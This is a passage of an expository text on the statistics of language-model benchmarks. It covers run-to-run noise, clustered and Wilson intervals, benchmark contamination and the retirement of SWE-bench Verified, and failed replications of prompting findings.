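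Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Such ranges grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is more useful for planning. If two equally good agents each run once, their scores will often differ by 2 points from this noise alone.

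They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so nine runs can show that an agent is better on these 500 tasks but not that it would be better on 500 others.

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a report on training agent models, found that scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified varied by 1.5 points across runs, while scores on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3. This roughly matches the square root in the formula, by which 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 3.0 on 127 and 4.7 on 50. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

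Repeating the tasks is a sensible response, and *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials of each task. But running 66 tasks five times each reduces the standard error much less than running 330 tasks once each. If success rates are spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the standard error for 66 tasks is 6.2 points with one trial per task and 4.2 with five, and more trials cannot bring it below about 3.6.

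When agents solve some tasks on a benchmark and fail others, their scores vary by chance, so a lead of two tasks out of 66 is weak evidence that one agent is better. This is true even if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing, which people sometimes give as a defense of tiny agent benchmarks. Wang accepts this defense for extreme cases, since nobody would ask for a larger sample if a model solved a famous open problem.

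### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the items are unrelated. In a reading test with ten questions on each passage, a model that misreads one passage may lose all ten. These errors add up when the ordinary formula expects them to cancel. The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>groups</sub> (Σ<sub>items in group</sub> (score − average))² ).

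If the items in a group have nothing in common, the standard error is about the same as before. If a model always gets them all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single item. Miller computed the standard error both ways for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

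Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much grouping matters when the number of items stays the same. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of an arithmetic problem from one template. For a small mathematics model, 100 problems from 100 templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A textbook rule explains most of the increase. With *m* items per group and a correlation ρ between items in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

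√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8, so by this rule the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The measured factor was larger, about 3.5, because the 100-template sample included much of a limited pool of templates and so varied unusually little.

Results on software tasks from the same repository are much less correlated. Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

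Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, and with two repositories only 53% of the intervals contained the right value. With one repository none did, since a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widens the interval accordingly. This worked well for average accuracy but not for pass@16.

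### Why the usual formula fails on small benchmarks

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem says that averages of many independent results approximately follow this curve, but the approximation can be poor for small tests. If a model gets 19 of 20 items right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, even though no score can exceed 100%. If it gets all 20 right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never makes mistakes.

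The usual 95% intervals are also inaccurate in less extreme cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, was also unreliable.

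For a single accuracy they recommend the Wilson interval, among others. The usual formula computes one standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method considers each possible true accuracy, with its own standard error, and keeps those that would make the observed score unsurprising. With *z* = 1.96, this works out as

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

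If a model answers 19 out of 20 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy is 76% to 99%. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same interval for the perfect score.

For paired comparisons and grouped items on small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian methods had close to the right coverage. The comparison somewhat favours those methods, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the distributions the methods assumed. Even when the assumptions didn't match, though, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones. On the 500-item example, the choice of method makes little difference.

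### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The error bar should include item noise if the score is meant to describe generalized accuracy (on all similar items), but not if it describes only benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own items). NIST's report AI 800-3 examines the consequences of this distinction using simulated data and results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages).

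Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √*n*, whatever claim they are making. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, explains that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. For example, if a model gives the same answers on every run, its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 items is known exactly, but the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 80%.

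NIST's preferred tool for generalized accuracy is the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance that model *i* gets item *j* right depends on the model's ability *a<sub>i</sub>* and the item's easiness *b<sub>j</sub>*:

log( chance of success / chance of failure ) = *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*.

The analyst treats the difficulties *b<sub>j</sub>* as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. The generalized accuracy is then the average over the whole curve rather than just the benchmark's items. On GPQA-Diamond, this method produced similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as the bell curve. If the difficulties don't follow one, the interval may be too narrow, though the method offers some ways to check.

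A mixed model can also show patterns that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Results on the table task varied less from run to run than results on the logic task, but more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, how often the models answered a question correctly had little to do with the difficulty label its writer gave it.

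### Is the benchmark the whole population?

Some people object that item noise isn't real, because nobody drew the 500 items at random from a larger pool. In their view, the items are the whole benchmark and every model answered all of them, so the scores have no sampling error.

The mathematics supports this if the items are all that matters. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, treats the scores on all *N* items as fixed numbers. The only error then comes from using a subset of *k* items, and it is proportional to

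√( (*N* − *k*) / (*k*(*N* − 1)) ),

which is zero when *k* = *N*. Wang gives examples where this view is right, such as a driving test with published questions that the candidate is supposed to memorize. Only run noise matters there.

Epidemiologists face the same objection when they study every case of a cancer in a country. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, concludes that confidence intervals make sense for such studies only if the researcher wants to generalize beyond those cases, for instance to future ones. How good the intervals are then depends on how closely the cases studied resemble the wider group. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), a paper on survey sampling, treats both describing the population studied and generalizing beyond it as sensible aims, but warns that an interval for one may be wrong for the other.

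The objection therefore fails for most uses of benchmarks. A customer who picks the new version because it scored 83% will use it on questions other than those 500 items. Psychologists recognized this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark used in 1973, in which two researchers compare how people handle nouns and verbs. Each picks a different list of words, and they get statistically significant results in opposite directions. Testing more people on the same lists would only make each researcher more confident in their own result. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how the field responded by adopting mixed models, which treat the words as a sample.

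The objection does raise a serious question about what wider population the items represent. Benchmark makers choose items because they are easy to score or because earlier models failed them, so the items may not represent the work a customer has in mind. A standard error estimates how much the score would vary with other items chosen in the same way, so it can't correct for how they were chosen.

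### What an error bar leaves out

The usual confidence interval reflects only the kinds of variation that the test sampled. A test run with one harness doesn't measure differences between harnesses, such as those that gave LLaMA 65B two different MMLU scores. *DeltaSelect* points out that repeated runs of an agent also miss the variation from retraining a model or implementing the method differently.

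If a judge model favours one system's style, that bias also remains however many items the test has. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces this part of the error. It also notes that testers can't measure run noise without repeating the test.

Error bars also don't account for choosing one result from many. Among 22 equally good models there are 231 possible pairs, and at the 5% level about 12 of them would appear to differ by chance alone. A company that tries twenty prompts and reports only the best score has the same problem, and readers can't correct for it if they don't know about the other nineteen attempts.

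A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong answer keys or contamination. Model A scored 90% on the 200 ShopMath items, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%, but only 61% on newly written problems.

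## Experiments that change the test questions

People found out that Model A had memorized answers only because somebody wrote new ShopMath problems. Experiments on real benchmarks use the same reasoning. If a score reflects a certain ability, it should stay about the same when the questions change but still require that ability.

Researchers can reword the items or put new numbers in them, write fresh items of matched difficulty, or keep the items and change the prompt or the answer format. With new or altered items, a lower score can have several causes:

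old score − new score = advantage from familiarity + added difficulty + chance.

When a model scores lower on changed questions, only the part of the drop that comes from losing its familiarity with the originals means that the old score was inflated. Standard errors indicate how much of the drop might be due to chance. The design's main weakness is that the changed questions may also be harder, in which case even a model that had never seen the originals would lose points.

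### Fresh problems of matched difficulty

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was for years the standard test of mathematical reasoning. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on it, but its problems had been public for three years. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models.

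Most of the work went into matching GSM8K's difficulty. The writers saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new one with that many steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. After a further quality audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 drafts were left. Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

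They then checked how well the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

The human baseline suggests that the two tests are similarly difficult, but it is imprecise because only 14 people took part. If the published spread is the variation between people, the true difference could range from a tenth fewer new problems solved to a quarter more. The two old models provide little further evidence, since they are so weak at arithmetic that they would fail most items on either test. Still, because the steps and answer sizes were also matched, difficulty is unlikely to explain a large drop in scores.

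The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems than on the originals at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so it had not just memorized answers.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed test problems from only that model's training data. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. Memorization also can't inflate high scores as much, because a model that can solve 95% of the items without it can gain at most 5 points.

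### The same problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Most models did worse on these than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

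They were struck by how much a model's score varied among the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, points out that chance alone produces such a spread. If a model gets 80% of problems right, its score on 100 unrelated problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

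The drop is also less general than it first appeared. ICLR Blogposts tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reran 20 of the models and compared each problem with its variants using a mixed-effects model. Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20, when chance alone would produce about one. The other 12 may have changed too, since a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points.

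Some of the new problems were also harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers, but the re-analysis found a clear shift towards larger ones. In one template, the total number of toys runs from 100 to 500, although the original problem had 62. Small models make more slips with larger numbers, and the slips add up over several steps. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this template right with probability

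0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 0.82,

compared with 0.87 if the numbers were closer to the original ones. The gap of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. It comes from a single template, though, and for Llama-3-8B the same calculation gives less than one point.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which roughly counts their digits, and included the total in the mixed model to account for number size across all the templates. The difference between old and new problems was then no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Number size is a plausible explanation for the difference in those four, but the result doesn't prove it, because adding a related variable also makes the estimate less precise.

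### Irrelevant details

The largest accuracy drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 percentage points. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts found the drops statistically significant for every model.

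*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run, tested whether the details were really irrelevant. The original problems of this type were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. With these details added, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell much as in the original study. But many of the details were ambiguous. One problem gave a price and added that the goods had cost €12 each last month, which left some doubt about which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the details to be irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost at most 2 points, which could be due to chance.

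So newer models can ignore a detail that clearly doesn't matter, at least in grade-school arithmetic. The re-run is weaker evidence about why the older models failed, because its filter was a language model and may have kept the details that language models most easily ignore. A second model used as a filter kept 36% of the details instead of 12%, though the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the kiwi problem well, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

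### New prompts and answer formats

If researchers keep the same problems and change only the prompt, the arithmetic doesn't get harder, but the task can, because the model also has to follow the new instructions.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* tested the eight affected models with four other prompts. Two used reworded example solutions, one with headings for the known quantities and the goal. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant under any of the four prompts. Phi-2's drop disappeared only when it wrote programs, which suggests it could set up the calculation but not always carry it out.

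Llama-3-8B did much worse with the reworded examples and often returned an empty answer. A tester who used only one of these prompts might have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic, when the format may have been the only problem. These explanations are guesses, since each rests on a few prompts and nobody examined the models' internal workings.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other prompts on GSM1k. The scores changed, but the general pattern of overfitting remained. The GSM1k finding is therefore more robust than the GSM-Symbolic finding, much of which depends on a particular prompt.

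Prompt sensitivity matters most for comparisons when it differs between models. If a new prompt lowered every model's score by 3 points, the ranking would stay the same. But Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 swapped places in the cybersecurity audit when the scoring method changed. A tester who wants to claim that one model is better should try several reasonable prompts and report the lead under each.

### Easy questions that models must always get right

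*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds changes to the questions into its score. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 544 items that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The items come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

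The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the items right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* answers right in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 0.97, that is 89% for four answers and 61% for sixteen (four tries at each of four variants). A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every try would therefore score much lower under the stricter rule, even if the variations had no effect on it. But if it always failed the same 3% of items and no others, repeating the items would not lower its score.

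A tester can separate this arithmetic from real fragility by comparing two measures that both require four correct answers. The first is how often a model gets the same variant right four times in a row, averaged over the four variants. The second is how often it gets all four variants right with one try at each. The two measures should agree if the variations don't matter.

Suppose a model always solves three of the variants and solves the fourth half the time. It passes the repeated-item test (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5<sup>4</sup>) / 4 = 77% of the time but gets all four variants right only 50% of the time. The 27-point gap comes entirely from differences between the variants. Some variants may be harder than others, so people should attempt all four as well.

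The 86% also doesn't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. People who use these models only for text would probably see fewer failures.

Showing that people do better than models on a test requires a decent sample of people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website used to include the claim that this baseline beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the claim has since been struck out. With nine people, a lead of about 2 points could easily depend on who took part.

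### Detecting contamination and estimating its effect

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a benchmark. This finds exact copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation, and outsiders usually can't do it because they don't have the data.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the probability a model assigns to the text of test items. A model that has seen a problem before will tend to assign its exact wording a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K items also tended to lose more points on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorization contributed to the inflated scores but leaves much of the inflation unexplained.

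OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which one model tries to get another to recite the answers. For each software task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. GPT-5 could see the fixes and might have revealed them, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

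Recitation proves that a model has seen an item, but it doesn't tell us how many points the model gained. Comparing its scores on items it can and can't recite is tempting but unreliable, because famous problems may also be easier. A better estimate uses fresh items and a model that is known to be clean:

effect of contamination ≈ (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (clean model's old score − clean model's new score).

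Model A's score on ShopMath fell from 90% to 61% after the questions changed, while Model B's stayed at 70%. If Model B is uncontaminated, the estimated effect of contamination on Model A's score is 29 − 0 = 29 points. Subtracting Model B's drop removes the effect of any added difficulty, provided that harder questions would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. The uncontaminated model should therefore be about as strong as the model being tested, so GPT-2 is a poor comparison for a modern model.

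### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had faulty scoring as well as contamination. Each item gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the code. The model writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and selected 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

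Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out what was limiting models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, so they rejected correct solutions. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

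OpenAI chose difficult problems for the audit, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would have scored around 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

A model that has memorized the published fix can score higher because it can use the names the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report left out, and that came from a later release of the software. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may mostly reflect how much of these projects a model has memorized.

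OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same questioning. The research group Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" in its collection of benchmarks.

### Tuning to a benchmark without copying it

A developer can also inflate a score without training on the test items. It could generate 100,000 worksheet problems in the style of ShopMath and train on those. It could also train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best ShopMath score. A search of the training data would find no copied items, and the model would have no memorized answers to reproduce.

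Several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that they had been tuned to do well on the benchmark. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They can't tell from their data how much of the drop came from tuning and how much from copied items.

Testing on fresh problems detects some forms of tuning better than others. If a company picks the model version that did best on the 200 ShopMath problems, part of that version's lead is luck and will disappear on new ones. But a model trained on 100,000 similar problems will probably do as well on fresh ShopMath problems, because they have the same style. To find out whether it has become better at arithmetic reasoning in general, testers need problems that look quite different, such as splitting a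 restaurant bill from a photograph of the receipt or finding the mistake in a household budget.

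## Repeating experiments on how models behave

Many findings about language models come from comparing the same model's behavior under two conditions. For example, a model might solve more problems when the prompt asks for step-by-step working, or agree more often when the user sounds sure. To replicate such a result, researchers have to find the same difference with new items, prompts or models, often after newer models have replaced the original ones.

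### Five prompting techniques

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate five published findings about prompts. In June 2024 they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They had found many faulty questions in existing benchmarks, so they hand-picked 150 sound items from each of five: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps) and the Cognitive Reflection Tests (questions that invite a quick wrong answer). Each model answered all 750 items with a plain prompt and again with each prompting technique.

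| Technique | Change to the prompt | Original finding | Average change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Adds "Let's think step by step" | 36% average improvement | None |
| ExpertPrompting | Gives the model an expert role | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1 point higher |
| EmotionPrompting | Adds a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative improvement | 1 point higher |
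| Sandbagging | Adds a biography of an educated or uneducated user | Worse answers for uneducated users | 1 point lower with either biography |
| Re-Reading | Repeats the question | Gains of 2.5 to 2.7 points | Significant gains for the Llama 3 models only |

Almost nothing else was significant. Step-by-step prompting significantly lowered Llama 3-70B's score on StrategyQA, by 11.3 points, but six models and five benchmarks made 30 such comparisons, and one or two would reach significance by chance. Vaugrante and colleagues warned that research on model behaviour might be heading for a replication crisis like psychology's.

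We can't use five hand-picked findings to estimate what share of all such findings would fail to replicate. A replication can fail because the original finding was false, was true only for certain items and prompts, or was true of older models but not newer ones. It can also fail because it was too small to detect the effect.

### What the null results rule out

If a model gets about 70% of 150 items right, a technique has to add about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With all 750 items, it has to add about 7 points. These estimates ignore pairing, and the published test results suggest the study did too. A gain of 8.67 points for Llama 3-70B on CommonsenseQA was therefore not significant (*p* = 0.14). A paired analysis of the same answers would probably have detected smaller effects.

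The test was easily large enough to detect a 36% improvement from chain-of-thought prompting, so these models did not improve by that much on these items. But it was too small to reliably detect gains as small as those in the original Re-Reading study. Outside the Llama 3 family, the largest gain from Re-Reading was 2 points, for Claude 3 Opus. This is close to both the original result and zero, so it is at most weak evidence against the original.

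Two of the other replications measured something different from the original studies. The ExpertPrompting study had a language model judge the quality of the answers, while the replication counted correct answers. An expert role could make answers fuller or clearer without making more of them correct. The sandbagging study used a test of truthfulness, while the replication used reasoning problems.

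Emotional prompting is the clearest case of an exaggerated original result. Its developers tried eleven phrases and emphasized the results of the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original data over all eleven, the relative improvement was only 2.58%.

Later tests with other models also found small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed very little for three recent open-weight models, though it varied more on social questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports average changes between −0.1% and 2.2%. The evidence is now strongly against a large general benefit, though some emotional phrases may help with some questions. Zhao and colleagues got more reliable gains by training a small program to choose an emotion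 for each question.

### When the model has changed

Chain-of-thought prompting probably failed to replicate for another reason. The original study tested models of the GPT-3 generation, which seldom showed their working unless the prompt asked for it. Many later models do so by default. In the replication, GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the instruction and 931 with it, and its accuracy hardly changed. The plain prompt was therefore a poor control condition, since the model was already doing some of what the instruction asks for. (A later section combines the evidence on chain-of-thought prompting from many studies.)

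To find out whether a model change explains a failed replication, researchers can test the old and new models on the replication's items. If only the old models show the effect, the original result was probably right about them. If the old models don't show it either, researchers can test them again with the original items and prompts. If the effect then returns, it depends on those items or prompts. Otherwise, the original result was probably due to error or chance. Each test has to be large enough to detect an effect of the original size.

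*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did much of this for a related technique, putting worked examples in the prompt. On two sets of mathematics problems, the examples helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B but generally didn't help recent strong ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models.

Cheng and colleagues also found a scoring error that had made the examples look useful for the newer models. Common harnesses took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer inside a special "boxed" marker, which the harness could miss. The examples led models to write answers in a format the harness could read, so their scores rose even though their reasoning was no better. After the scoring was fixed, the advantage disappeared for strong models but remained for the older ones.

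Repeating an experiment on a model requires access to the model originally tested. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) repeated part of a programming study with GPT-4o, using the same temperature and the same 195 tasks. Scores were 6.5 points lower on average than in the original, and the benefit of adding examples to the prompt shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. The setup may explain the drop, since Rudyk and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a reseller and limited the length of its answers, but the model offered under that name could also have changed.

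They also compared older and newer models from three families and concluded that the effects of prompting techniques change differently between versions in each family. Including examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but helped Qwen2.5 more than Qwen2. The conclusion is plausible but weakly supported, because many of the effects amount to only a few tasks. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5 solved 69, 74 and 75 tasks in three runs, a spread as large as many of the effects.

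A behaviour can even reverse in newer models. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran identical tests on models released over four years. Ending a statement with "right?" made older models more likely to endorse it and newer ones less likely, with shifts of up to 32 points. Someone who tested only a recent model would therefore contradict the earlier result, though both findings would be correct. Parikh recommends tests with fixed wording that cost a few dollars or less per model and that researchers can repeat with each release.

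A behavior can also change much faster in one company's models than in another's. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model gives advice that neglects what the user wants to achieve. The rate fell 13- to 15-fold between generations of OpenAI models but barely changed for Gemini because it was already near zero.

Another response to changing models is to test many of them at once. An earlier study used a single OpenAI model, since withdrawn, to test whether a language model keeps track of a character's false beliefs. In the test stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gave the same stories to 41 open-weight models. In 14 of them, the predicted location depended significantly on what the character had seen, always in the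 right direction. Some models therefore do track false beliefs, and size is part of the reason, since accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. The statistical test was strict, so the other 27 may include models with weaker effects.

Even a technique that works may stop being worth using. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 35 software-engineering techniques from a 2026 conference with a single automatically written prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt did better for between 37% and 63% of the papers. Many of the techniques had therefore stopped being the best way to do the task within about a year, though this doesn't show that they never worked or that they wouldn't also help the newer model.

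### Do GPT models reason by analogy?

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates number grids, letter puzzles and other analogy problems. The letter puzzles were similar to this one: if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of the problems. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

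Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that similar puzzles might be in the training data. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and made the letters move two places instead of one. In an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b", for example, "x y l k" becomes "x y l b". GPT-3, which had succeeded on the normal puzzles, got under 10% right on four of the six new puzzle types, while 121 students did about as well on the new puzzles as on the normal ones. But the experiment couldn't show that GPT-3 had relied on memorization, because the new puzzles might have required some other skill that it lacked.

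Webb and colleagues proposed that the missing skill was counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time were bad at this. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions. It then solved 70 of 120 puzzles, a rate statistically indistinguishable from people's. A new shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same result, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorized the published puzzles.

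However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The version with code could write out its reasoning before answering, while the version without code had to give only its answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. One puzzle type does give the counting explanation some support. GPT-4 got nine out of ten of these puzzles wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the gap between letters. The experiment established that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles with suitable help, but it is much weaker evidence for the original claim about GPT-3, which had no such help.

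Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first repeated the original letter puzzles with GPT-3 and got similar scores, so the original numbers were sound. They then changed the number grids by moving the missing entry from the bottom right corner, where it had always been, to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%.

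Difficulty with counting doesn't explain this drop well, because GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine checks. Memorized number sequences don't explain it well either, because replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed its score. The cause may be that language models write from left to right, which would make a blank at the end easiest for them to fill. Whatever the cause, GPT-4's success depended on the layout much more than people's did.

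By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3, so Lewis and Mitchell couldn't test it on the grids. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the original number grids on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. They confirmed the direction and significance of the reported effects, so the original result was not limited to GPT-3.

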